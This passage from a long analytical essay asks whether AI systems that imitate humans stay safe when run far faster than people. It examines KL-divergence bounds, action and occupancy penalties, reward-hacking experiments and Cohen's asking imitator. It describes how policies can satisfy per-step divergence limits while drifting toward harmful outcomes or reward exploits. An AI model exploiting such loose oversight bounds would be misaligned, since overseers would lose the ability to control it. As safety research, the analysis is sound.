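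They then retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token:

| Total budget | Average per token, 256-token chats | Average per token, 512-token chats | Share of empty teacher messages in the longer chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.039 nats | 0.020 nats | About the same |
| 20 nats | 0.078 nats | 0.039 nats | Higher |

The agent with half the divergence per token did not look more like the original model than the other agent did. Both agents used up their divergence in making the switch near the start, and a longer chat only added more tokens after it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence over the whole run.

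DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at 848 tokens a second in the rack test. At that speed, an average of 0.078 nats per token could add up to 2 billion nats in a year. To hold the year's total to 20 nats, the developer would have to keep the average below a billionth of a nat per token.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity does not come from earning a high reward, so the claim that the highest-scoring policies are simple remains untested. A silent teacher is rude, but this is milder than the failure Cohen and colleagues fear, which they say both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to produce. As a remedy, they propose measuring divergence from a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the human gives it.

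### Similar actions, different states

A limit on divergence in actions may also fail to constrain where those actions lead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares two ways of keeping a system close to a trusted base policy, such as a human's. One is an *action penalty* for choosing differently from the base policy in the situations the system encounters. The other is an *occupancy penalty* for spending time in different states, or for taking actions in states where the base policy seldom takes them. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of its time over states and actions.

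One of their examples is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the system decides how much insulin to give. Its designers want healthy patients, but its score prioritizes the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, its individual actions stay close to the base policy's. Over time, however, the small reductions push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which the base policy rarely allows.

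Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of action penalty can rule this out. They construct environments in which some policy beats the base policy on score minus penalty but does worse by the designers' standard. They can do this for any score that correlates imperfectly with what the designers want, any penalty from a broad family that includes KL divergence, and any fixed scaling of that penalty. In the construction, the system is in a good state and can move irreversibly to a bad one that scores well. The base policy makes this move with a small probability at each step, and the altered policy with twice that probability. If the probabilities are 1% and 2%, the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.004 nats per step, but after 50 steps the altered policy has moved 64% of the time, compared with 39% for the base policy.

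This result fits the advice to count totals. The penalty in the theorem is an average over steps, so it shrinks towards zero as the two probabilities do. But the total penalty accumulated by the time the altered policy moves stays at about 0.2 nats on average, whether the probabilities are 1% and 2% or a hundred times smaller.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a system that only writes text and receives no outside replies, if one adds up the action divergences instead of averaging them. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this is because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, so the state already records every action. The penalties differ when the system uses tools or talks to people, as coding agents do. A limit on the KL divergence between whole runs also limits how far the states reached can diverge, because the run so far determines the current state and ignoring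 detail cannot increase the divergence. The reverse doesn't hold, since two systems can spend their time in the same states but reach them in different ways.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems with both penalties in the glucose simulator and in a COVID-19 pandemic simulator. In the pandemic simulator, the system sets the level of lockdown, and its score leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The table shows the reward by the designers' standard, where closer to zero is better. Each penalty figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength they found.

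| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Flawed score, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Flawed score, best action penalty | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Flawed score, best occupancy penalty | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| Designers' true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In both the glucose and pandemic simulators, the action penalty prevented disaster but left the system no better than the base policy. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the possible improvement for glucose and 21% for the pandemic. Action penalties did better in a traffic simulator, where the best one achieved 73% of the possible improvement, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty.

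The occupancy penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the flawed score and the true reward under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · [ gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is a measure of divergence between occupancy measures that penalizes rare states more heavily than KL divergence does. With *r* = 0.8 and a gain in score of one standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is 0.125 standard deviations at χ² = 2.25. Once χ² exceeds about 2.8, the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

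### Good changes that look like bad ones

Limits on the states reached can also stop a system from improving. Suppose a safe policy scores 10, a better policy scores 14 at a divergence of 2 from the safe one, and a policy that exploits a loophole scores 30 at a divergence of 5. If the penalty is λ times the divergence, the better policy beats the safe one only when 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the exploiting policy only when 14 − 2λ > 30 − 5λ, so λ must be above 5.3. No λ meets both conditions, so the better policy never scores highest.

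Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that this often happens. In four small grid worlds, they trained a safe policy in a version without the loophole, an exploiting policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the intended reward. They then checked whether any penalty on the states and actions reached would rank the good policy above the other two. In a world where a switch makes the reward for worthless rocks higher than for diamonds, no strength of penalty worked in any of ten training runs. In the other three worlds, the share of runs with a workable penalty ranged from none to all, depending on the world, the measure of divergence and how they turned the learned values into a policy.

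The objection concerns usefulness more than safety, because a strong enough penalty would still keep the system away from the loophole but would leave it with the safe policy. The test ranked finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. Its worlds were also tiny compared with the glucose simulator, where an occupancy penalty still allowed large gains. Opryshko and colleagues also propose a rival method, in which the system forecasts how learning from each new experience would change its behaviour and rejects the experience if the change would lower value by its current estimate. This method performed as well as training on the intended reward in all their tasks, but it needs some initial data without any exploitation.

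The objection is especially strong for a system that runs much faster than humans. People who hope it will do a thousand years of research want it to reach states that no human has reached. A tight limit on the states it reaches rules those out along with the dangerous ones, unless the human it is compared with has also had a thousand years. Nobody has data on which states such a person would reach.

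### What carries over to a pure imitator

Unlike the systems in these studies, a pure imitator has no score that pulls it away from human behaviour. A quantilizer with *q* = 1 discards nothing, so the factor 1/*q* is one at each step and stays one over any number of steps. After a new event, an ideal learner that only samples from its own predictions would follow the high-scoring policy with a probability about equal to the weight it gives that policy, which at 30 extra bits could be as low as one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that simple inhuman behaviours are fairly unlikely when the imitator acts without an optimizer. The silent teacher is therefore evidence about imitators that developers later train with rewards, but only weak evidence about imitators without that training.

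The differences between the learned model and the person do carry over to an unoptimized imitator. It would make each of the model's mistakes at the low rate the model assigns it, but a fast system has many more chances to make them. At 848 tokens a second, a model gets through 22,000 chats of 256 tokens in under two hours, so a mistake it makes in one chat out of 22,000 would occur several times a day.

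Selection can also return without further training. At 1,000 times human speed, a system could draft 1,000 versions of a line of code in the time a programmer takes to write one, and a company would be tempted to keep whichever version does best on its tests. Keeping the best of *n* drafts can make any kind of draft up to *n* times as likely, which is the limit for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. That factor applies once if the company selects once, among finished programs, but the factors multiply if it selects at every line. An argument that relies on pure imitation therefore has to cover how people use the model's outputs as well as how they trained it.

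### Steps are not dates

Like the theorems on imitation, a whole-run bound compares the machine with a human who takes the same number of steps. Suppose a programmer has a 10⁻¹² chance of causing some harm in each year of work. Over a thousand years, the chance is about 10⁻⁹. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among complete thousand-year plans causes the harm with probability at most 10⁻⁸, as the bound guarantees. But if it carries out its plan in one calendar year, its chance of causing the harm that year can be 10,000 times the programmer's. A factor of 10 comes from selection and depends on *q*, while the remaining factor of 1,000 comes from speed and is the same for every *q*.

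Occupancy measures have a similar limitation because they record only the share of time that a system spends in each state. A machine could spend the same share of its time in a dangerous state as a person does and so incur no penalty. At 1,000 times human speed, it would take 1,000 times as many steps in that state each year.

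## The view that a greatly accelerated human is no longer a human-bounded system

Per-step and whole-run bounds both compare the machine with a human who has the same history. At 1,000 times human speed, that history soon becomes longer than any human life. Suppose a perfect imitator of a 30-year-old programmer starts work on 1 January. By early February, counting the programmer's 30 years, it has lived through more subjective time than the longest recorded human life of 122 years. After that, observing people can't show whether the programmer would have written the imitator's next line of code.

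Sceptics conclude that such a system is no longer human-bounded, even if it never makes a mistake. Imitation errors can in principle be checked against what people do, but even a flawless imitator eventually reaches situations where nobody has observed what a person would do. More data from ordinary lives doesn't help, because two policies could match the programmer exactly on every history up to 122 years long and then diverge, with one continuing to write careful code and the other neglecting the project. Both have zero KL divergence from the programmer on every record that human lives could supply, so which policy training produces depends on how the training method extrapolates.

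### Joe and Bob

Even people who favour imitation face this problem. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed building a trustworthy AI in stages. A person takes advice from an AI slightly more intelligent than they are, under a protocol meant to prevent the advice from doing harm on average. An imitator then learns to copy the person and the advisor together, and takes the person's place in the next round. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe.

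Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked why anyone would need the stages. If a developer could search through possible learning algorithms and find one that matches an adult called Joe, including how Joe learns, it would be enough to "run a million copies of it at 100× speed" and have them work together on the risks from AI. Byrnes doubts that imitation can capture how people learn over months, so he granted the premise only for the sake of argument.

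Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since no human has lived that long. Wyeth thought the two of them agreed on this.

The objection applies only to some ways of running Joe, because a copy leaves the human range when its unbroken experience gets too long, however much work all the copies do together. At 100 times human speed, a copy experiences 100 subjective years in one calendar year and 1,000 in ten. A Joe who started at 40 would be 140 after the first calendar year. The million copies would together experience 100 million subjective years in that year. If the operators restarted each copy every 3.65 days, the total would be the same, but no copy would experience more than one subjective year.

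In an earlier forum discussion, one commenter imagined a more extreme case, in which the brain of Bob, a clever person who wants the best for humanity, is copied and run at a million times normal speed. If someone were a year away from building dangerous AI, Bob would have a million subjective years to think of a way to prevent disaster. The commenter described this as taking a weak system that people trust and "overclocking it but not otherwise affecting it". If Bob were 30 when copied, his subjective age would exceed the longest human lifespan on record after about 48 minutes.

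The commenter thought the main difficulty was finding a Bob whom people could trust with this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, answered that the copying would fail first, leaving developers with imperfect Bobs that would become deadly when scaled up to vast amounts of work. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a faithful simulation, because they would break the actual Bob.

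It makes some difference whether developers copy Bob's brain or train a model on his behaviour. Running a brain emulation would at least produce an answer to what Bob does in year 5,000, although nobody could check it in advance, and it would depend on whether developers let the simulated brain age and what company they give it. A model trained on his behaviour would have to extrapolate from a few years or decades of data, so what it does as Bob in year 5,000 would depend partly on the training method.

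Another participant argued that an AI that imitates safety researchers is at least as likely to succeed as the researchers themselves, and perhaps more likely because it may have more time. This argument has its full strength only if the imitation is correct and does the kind of research the actual humans would do, and a million years of solitary planning is not that kind of research. The argument also depends on extra time being purely beneficial, which the sceptic doubts because a person's values might change over so long a life.

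### Three candidates for the comparison human

The sceptic's conclusion depends on whom one compares the machine with. Take a perfect imitator of a programmer that runs for one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed:

| Comparison human | Available evidence | What the bound permits in that year | Is the imitator bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real programmer over the same dates | Plentiful records of what programmers do in a year | What one programmer could achieve in a year | No |
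| The same programmer with 1,000 subjective years | Ordinary careers, and nothing beyond a human lifetime | Whatever the programmer would do in 1,000 years | Yes, by definition |
| An institution that spends 1,000 person-years | Records of firms, laboratories and universities | What a firm of 1,000 people could achieve in a year | In the amount of work, but not in kind |

The real programmer is the easiest of these to observe, and the comparison captures what people fear about speed, but it allows almost no speedup. Suppose an operator let the machine do a year's worth of steps in just under nine hours on 1 January, then switched it off until the following January. The machine and the programmer would have taken the same number of steps by 31 December, but on the evening of 1 January the machine would have had a year's worth of steps in which to produce results and the programmer only a day's.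 If the bound has to hold on every date, the machine can never get ahead of the human pace. Allowing it to be twice as likely as the programmer to reach a rare result would permit a speedup of about two.

Giving the programmer the same 1,000 subjective years removes this restriction but makes the comparison useless as a test. A perfect imitator would pass at any speed, and nobody would know when an imperfect one had failed. It also isn't clear who the 1,000-year-old programmer is, because no human lives that long. Different assumptions about whether they age, forget or have companions of the same speed produce different people.

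Even the early decades of that life have no real human counterpart. A colleague who answers a question in ten minutes would seem to take a week. People have had 40-year careers, but never with colleagues that slow, so the evidence starts to become scarce well before the machine passes the age of the oldest human.

A firm of a thousand programmers working for a year is the most useful comparison for many purposes, because such firms can exist and people know roughly what they can and cannot do. But the firm takes in a thousand person-years of conversations, tests and news, while the fast programmer sees only one year of the world, so the firm would probably be better at finding out what its customers want. The fast programmer might be better at designing something so intricate that one person has to hold all of it in their head, so the firm's record doesn't set an upper limit on what the AI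 can do. The firm's members can also disagree with one another, report wrongdoing and quit, which is partly why people know what to expect from firms.

This comparison also lacks evidence at larger scales. Byrnes's million Joes would do as much thinking in a year as 100 million people, more than half the American labour force, and no institution of that size has ever worked on a single project.

### A person with amnesia and a file of notes

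Developers choose the comparison human when they collect training data as well as when they judge the finished system, because the data determines whom the system imitates. This became clear in the 2019 discussion of Cohen's plan to imitate a group of people in a house with a computer. In that discussion, Wei Dai doubted that anyone could control 7 billion such imitations. Soon afterwards, he described a related training method in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019).

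When Wei Dai pressed for details, Cohen described a version of the plan in which training never stops. At every step, either the machine or the people in the house choose the next action. The machine keeps many models of the people and updates its confidence in each whenever they act. If it expects to learn more than some threshold ε from seeing their next action, it hands the step to them. Otherwise it draws an action from a blend of its models, weighted by its confidence in each. When it acts alone,

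KL(H ‖ M) ≤ ε / w,

where H is the people's policy, M is the blend and w is the machine's confidence in the correct model of the people. This holds because the expected information gain is the confidence-weighted average of every model's divergence from the blend. The correct model contributes w · KL(H ‖ M) to that average, and no other model contributes a negative amount. With ε = 0.001 nats and w = 0.5, the divergence is at most 0.002 nats.

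This seems to answer the sceptic, because a machine in the three-hundredth subjective year of a project doesn't have to guess what a person would do at that point. It can give the project to a person and observe what they do.

Wei Dai pointed out that if the imitation is much faster than the real humans, they cannot see all of its inputs. When they do step in, they act without knowing most of what has happened. The machine then learns from their actions, so the models that predict them best will be models of someone who forgot most of the inputs or never saw them. Cohen withdrew a suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook, but expected them to remain competent at other tasks. The people could look back through the history, even if they had time for only the last hundred or so actions. If they chose one action in a thousand, as in an example Cohen used later, those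 hundred would be about a tenth of the actions since their previous turn.

The opposite mismatch is easier to handle. In an example from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person operates an AI by remote control and has inputs that the AI lacks. The AI can still try to predict the person's behaviour from its own sensor readings. The person's extra information only makes them harder to predict. If the AI has inputs that the person lacks, it learns to ignore them.

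Wei Dai asked how someone would teach such a machine to write a program after seeing only a small part of what it had done. Cohen answered that the person could search for the observation that started the project, and that the work could be well commented and documented. Wei Dai concluded that a perfect imitation would behave like a human who has amnesia between steps but can review earlier actions and write notes. The machine could keep its memories, but it wouldn't use them, because it models someone who doesn't have them. Cohen agreed and added that a single step could be a large chunk of the program.

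The training set-up therefore compares the system with an ordinary person who has just been handed a 300-year-old file, rather than with a programmer who has 300 years of experience, since no such programmer exists. We can observe what the ordinary person would do. This answers the sceptic's objection to the per-step bound, but not to the per-outcome bound, because the system would still do a thousand years of work within one year.

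Wei Dai worried that an imitation might work out what it was and panic, since its situation would be far from anything in the training data. Cohen suggested asking whether the real humans wonder if they are real when they step in to choose an action. They presumably don't, because they know they are sitting in a house, and an accurate imitation would behave the same way. An emulation of Bob's brain would lack that protection because it would react to its own situation.

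Cohen's design doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps imitating the same person, either. Wei Dai noticed that it might use a different model of the human for each action, and so give two different answers when asked twice about the weather. Cohen's remedy was to have the machine choose its actions jointly, which amounts to keeping one model until the people next step in, after which it might switch. If it did, a run lasting subjective centuries would imitate a series of slightly different people sharing one file.

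### What the amnesia costs

Wei Dai expected a person who has only notes to program less well than one who remembers. Byrnes later took a stronger position in the discussion of the 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Byrnes described a woman who spends some weeks teaching herself linear algebra from textbooks and keeps a scratchpad. She can use her notes because she has been learning the whole time. If she could send the finished notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the concepts.

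A commenter replied that notes can substitute for memory to a greater extent in a language model. A model could learn to write explanations that suit the way it reads, and to try another explanation when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. Many of them already resemble the worker with amnesia in one respect, because most AI systems, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, do not remember in one conversation what a user explained in the last.

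The length of a step limits how much an imitated human can benefit from learning. If some mathematics takes six weeks to learn and memory resets every evening, the person never gets to use it. The loss is much smaller if memory resets once a year, but a trainer would then need a year to demonstrate a single step. It is therefore hard to keep demonstrations short while giving the imitated human time to learn.

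Asking people for help also slows the machine down. If it hands over a fraction *f* of its steps, and works *k* times as fast as people on the rest, its overall speedup is

1 / ( f + (1 − f)/k ).

At *k* = 1,000, handing one step in a thousand to people halves the speedup to about 500. If they need as long to read the file as to take the step, the speedup falls to about 333.

The method in Wei Dai's post avoids some of the waiting. People label a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. Because the machine cannot predict which cases will be sampled, good behaviour on those cases is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. The training data would then include late stages of a long project as well as early ones. But Wei Dai warns that a machine built with current techniques might behave very badly while it is still adjusting to a new kind of situation. A fast machine could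 work through years' worth of other cases in the day that someone takes to label one.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

Developers could also keep each run short enough that there are humans to compare it with. At 1,000 times human speed, a 40-hour working week takes 2.4 minutes, after which the operator could delete the imitator's memory and start again. A run could even last ten subjective years, or 3.65 calendar days, since many people have spent ten years on one problem. In practice, the training data would limit the length of a run, because a developer is far more likely to have recorded a programmer's week than a programmer's decade.

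Wyeth accepted that short simulations on many problems in parallel would be powerful, but expected them to be much less capable than AI built in easier ways. The staged proposal therefore adds advice instead of more time to think. A real person takes the advice in the first round, so there is an actual human to compare the system with. In later rounds an imitator takes the advice, and the comparison to a human then depends on every earlier copy. Wyeth has since come to doubt that the plan is workable, because a language model can draw on a massive amount of calculation stored during training, which makes it hard to limit how much more intelligent the advisor is than whoever it advises.

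Short runs lose whatever a person gains from decades spent on one subject. Operators could recover part of this by having each imitator leave notes for the next, but a thousand subjective years of week-long runs would require about 52,000 handovers. Although each imitator would experience only a week, the notes it received might be unlike any a person has received. If so, the operators would have to show samples of the notes to real people and watch what they did, which would bring back the delays of Cohen's design.

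### Institutions that outlast people

Some universities have existed for more than 900 years, so humans have experience with very long projects. But a university lasts that long by replacing its members every few decades with people who grew up elsewhere. Its history is therefore good evidence about what successive people can do over ordinary careers, but poor evidence about how a single mind would act if it worked for centuries.

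A developer who wanted to rely on this evidence would also have to retire the imitators. At 1,000 times human speed, a 40-year career would end after about 15 days, and the replacements would come from a society that had barely changed. Over 900 years, a real university absorbs new languages, sciences and laws, and outsiders have time to notice problems and reform it. The accelerated university would go through the same 900 years in less than 11 months, and outsiders would have only that long to correct it.

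Institutions are also a looser standard of safety than individuals. Cohen and Hutter's premise is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. No institution has either, but some have come closer than any individual has. At its height, the British Empire ruled almost a quarter of the world's population.

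## Do small departures from human behaviour add up over a long run?

Acting like a human at each step is enough only if small differences from the human have small effects. They do over a short run, but over a long run a system can stay almost indistinguishable from a person at every step and still become likely to do something the person would almost certainly never do. The risk depends on whether the differences push in the same direction and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

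### What a millionth of a nat per step allows

Suppose a system diverges from the human by at most ε nats at every step, and so by at most Tε nats over a run of T steps. Let B be some event, such as the loss of a company's entire customer database. It has probability q when the human acts throughout and probability p when the system does. An observer who learns only whether B happened has less evidence about who was acting than one who sees the whole run, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no answers can't exceed the divergence between the runs:

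p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ Tε.

Splitting up the logarithms turns the left-hand side into

p · ln(1/q) + (1 − p) · ln[1/(1 − q)] − [−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)].

The middle term is never negative. The last bracket is never more than ln 2, the value it takes when p is one half. Dropping the middle term, putting ln 2 in place of the bracket and rearranging gives

p ≤ (Tε + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

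*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) lists this bound along with several sharper ones. The table applies it to an event with a one in a billion chance under the human, when the system may diverge by a millionth of a nat per line of code:

| Lines | Total divergence allowed | Highest possible chance of the event | Time at the programmer's pace | Time at 1,000 times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
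| 10,000 | 0.01 nats | 3% | 10 months | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 10 nats | 52% | 800 years | 10 months |
| 100 million | 100 nats | No limit | 8,000 years | 8 years |

Over ten months, the same limit on each line of code keeps the probability of the event below 3% at the programmer's pace but allows it to reach 52% at a thousand times that pace.

The 3% comes mostly from rounding up to ln 2. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 0.08%, which is still about 795,000 times the human's chance. At ten million lines the two methods agree, and at about 21 million the limit disappears.

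A system can come close to these limits without any single step being conspicuous. Suppose the programmer has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of causing the event at each line, or one in a billion over ten million lines. The machine can raise the chance per line to one in 19 million while diverging from the programmer by only a millionth of a nat per line, which gives it a 41% chance of causing the event over ten million lines.

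The departures in this example add up because they all make the same event more likely. If the machine differed from the programmer only in how it named variables, the divergence could reach the full 10 nats without making the event any more likely. The bound limits how much harm a given divergence could do, and a developer who knows nothing about the direction of the departures has to plan for that much.

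### Training limits the divergence in the other direction

Developers don't normally train a system to meet this limit. Behaviour cloning and language-model training minimize the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of ln[1/M(a | h)] over the human's recorded actions. As Foster and colleagues point out, this fits the distribution of whole runs by maximum likelihood. It reduces KL(H_T ‖ M_T), with the human first, whereas the derivation above requires KL(M_T ‖ H_T).

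The human-first divergence has a practical advantage. It averages over histories that people have actually produced, so developers can check a model against records that they kept out of the training data. It also limits rare events, but less usefully. If KL(H_T ‖ M_T) is at most δ and q is tiny, the same reasoning gives approximately

p ≤ 1 − e^(−δ).

At δ = 0.01 nats the limit is 1%, and at 10 nats it is 99.995%. The formula no longer contains the human's probability q, so at 0.01 nats the limit is 1% whether the human causes the event once in a billion runs or never. Knowing that people never do something therefore gives no extra protection, although this is the knowledge that people most want to use when they argue that imitation is safe.

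### How one mistake leads to another

The older theory of imitation learning counts mistakes instead of nats. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that mistakes can compound. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability m in the situations that the human encounters. Over T steps, its chance of making a mistake is about Tm. That mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the imitator may keep making mistakes for up to T more steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²m.

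This worst case can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction in a sequence builds on the one before. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 steps when it sees the correct previous answer can get 284 out of 1,000 wrong when it has to use its own previous answer instead. A wrong answer carries forward until another error happens to cancel it.

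Running a system at 1,000 times human speed for the same calendar time multiplies T² by a million. The number of mistakes can't exceed the number of steps, but a mistake rate that is harmless at human speed may be harmful at the higher speed.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the imitator acts, the human labels what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds the labels to the training data and retrains it. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTm, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the human takes over straight afterwards.

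The improvement depends on u. A bug that the next test run catches takes a programmer an hour to fix, however long the project is, so u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T. But if the imitator deletes the only copy of an archive in the first week, even the best programmer can't recover it, and the harm may last for the rest of the run. Then u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The number of training rounds also grows roughly in proportion to u times T, and each round needs a human to label new situations.

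### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster and colleagues found that part of the T² came from how earlier researchers had trained imitators and measured their errors. They consider the chance that the imitator and the human disagree anywhere in a run, rather than the share of wrong steps. Both have the same history until they first disagree, so this chance is the same over the human's runs as over the imitator's, and errors don't compound.

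For a human who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that the imitator's expected reward falls short of the human's by at most

8R · ln(200N) / n,

with 99% confidence, where N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidate policies, about 15,300 demonstrations bring the shortfall below 1% of R, whether a run has a hundred steps or a hundred million.

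Two conditions must hold to keep the shortfall from growing with the length of the run, T. First, the total reward must stay within R however long the run is, as it does when the reward is for finishing a project. If every step earns reward, R grows with T, and so does the shortfall. Second, the imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise the number of candidate policies grows very quickly with T. A human whose behaviour varies is harder to imitate. When every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with T².

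Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of different lengths. The imitators' shortfall did not grow with run length, and in the game it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The result is encouraging about error compounding, but it is of little use for runs that last subjective centuries, because each of the n demonstrations has to be a complete run of the same length. To cover a thousand-year project, the developer in the example would need 15,300 records, each of a programmer working for a thousand years.

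Demonstrations alone also can't rule out very rare events. Under Foster and colleagues' bound on the distance between whole runs, an imitator trained on n demonstrations could still have a probability of up to about 37/n of causing an event the human never causes, again with a million candidate policies and 99% confidence. Getting this below one in a billion would take about 37 billion demonstrations.

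### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, drops the assumption that the developer can start the task over. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email and can't reboot a relationship after offending someone. As in Cohen's 2019 design, training never ends and the imitator can hand steps to the human. At every step, the pessimistic imitator does the following:

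1. It weighs each candidate model of the human by its prior weight and by how well it has predicted the actions that the human chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the human to choose the action.

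Suppose the imitator keeps two models of the programmer. One assigns probability 0.9 to writing a test and 0.1 to moving on, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, so it writes the test with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the programmer. The 2019 design would have blended the two models. Taking the minimum is safer because, as long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the programmer would.

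If the imitator asks the human with probability θ, an action's total probability, counting both the imitator's own choices and the human's answers, is at most 1 + θ times its probability for the human. An action that the human never takes therefore still has probability zero.

Everything then depends on how quickly θ falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over an endless run has an expected value of at most

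s = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. The imitator may never stop asking entirely, but it must ask less and less often. Over t steps, the expected number of questions is at most (t²s)^(1/3), so it grows no faster than t^(2/3).

The total divergence from the human over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3). Taking 1,000 times as many steps raises the limit on the total by a factor of 100, whereas a fixed limit per step would raise it by a factor of 1,000. In this sense, small departures still add up, but more and more slowly.

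In the travel-agency simulation, the imitator chose among half a million models of the human and asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 timesteps. The simulated clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

### Which events stay unlikely

The paper's last theorem says that events which are unlikely enough under the human stay unlikely under the imitator. In the course of the proof, Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator's probability p of a bad event and the human's probability q satisfy

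p · e^(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)) ≤ q.

Here p covers only runs in which the true model is never dropped. Such runs have a probability of at least 1 − α/w.

Setting p to one shows where the protection runs out. The theorem rules out certainty only for events whose probability under the human is below

e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)).

This threshold falls as the run gets longer, so the theorem covers fewer events. With 10 possible actions, α = 0.01 and a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, s is about 2.5 billion. Over the 12,500 lines a programmer writes in a year, an event must have a probability below about 10⁻³¹⁸'⁰⁰⁰ under the human for the theorem to cover it. Over the 12.5 million lines a machine writes in a year at 1,000 times that speed, the exponent is a hundred times larger, at about −32 million, and nobody could distinguish either probability from zero by studying people.

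These numbers partly reflect loose constants. Asking can at most double an action's probability at any step, so the imitator is at most 2^t times as likely as the human to cause any event within t steps. Over 12,500 lines, this crude bound already gives a meaningful limit for events that the human would cause with probability below about 10⁻³⁷⁶³. In this example, the theorem gives a tighter bound only after 7.6 billion lines, which would take a machine 600 years to write even at 1,000 times human speed.

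The guarantee also leaves a 10% chance that the imitator drops the true model at some point. Reducing α to 0.0001 would cut that chance to 0.1% but make the theorem's exponents another hundred times larger.

Events that the human would never cause are an exception. If q is zero, p is also zero after any number of steps and at any speed, as long as the true model stays among those kept. This protection is much stronger than what ordinary training gives. But it requires models that assign a probability of exactly zero to some actions, and language models typically assign every possible token at least a tiny probability.

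### What speed does to the assumptions

The theorems assume that the true human is one of the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues allow the candidates to include every program that runs in a reasonable time, so the assumption is mild in principle. They acknowledge that in practice there will always be some mismatch between a computer model and a person. If every candidate is slightly wrong about what a programmer does in an unfamiliar situation, even the lowest probability they give an action can be too high. Cohen and colleagues think a close enough approximation would plausibly keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it.

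The theorems on total divergence and unlikely events also assume what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it, and the human's choices must not depend on who chose the earlier actions. Otherwise, events can unfold differently even if the imitator copies the human perfectly.

A visible difference in speed breaks this assumption. A programmer who writes 50 lines in an eight-hour day takes almost ten minutes per line, while a machine at 1,000 times that speed takes 0.6 seconds. Colleagues can tell which of them wrote a line from how fast it arrives or from its time stamp. A colleague who receives a day's work within half a minute may stop checking it, send more, or raise the alarm. The programmer who steps in to choose one line can also see that someone else wrote the previous thousand, and may be more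 or less careful as a result.

The theorems on how often the imitator asks, and on how closely its choices approach the human's, do not assume fairness, so they still hold. To restore the other theorems, an operator could delay each action until a human would have finished it, but this gives up the speedup. Or the operator could confine the system to a sealed environment with no clock and no people, such as an isolated computer where it works on a mathematical problem. The guarantee would then cover what happens inside the environment, but not what happens once people see the results.

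The human answers at human speed even in a sealed environment. If an imitator at 1,000 times human speed asked the human for help on about 1.5% of its steps, the share in the travel-agency simulation, it would run about 63 times as fast as a human overall. The share falls as the run goes on, so a longer run would be faster on average. But with the values in the example above, the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step for the first 2.5 billion steps, and it guarantees an average of one question per thousand steps only after about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ steps.

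### How accuracy changes over a long task

Experiments on language models show more typical cases than the worst cases described by theorems. Almost all of these experiments compare a model's outputs with correct answers instead of with a particular human's choices, so they are indirect evidence about imitation, but they show whether mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

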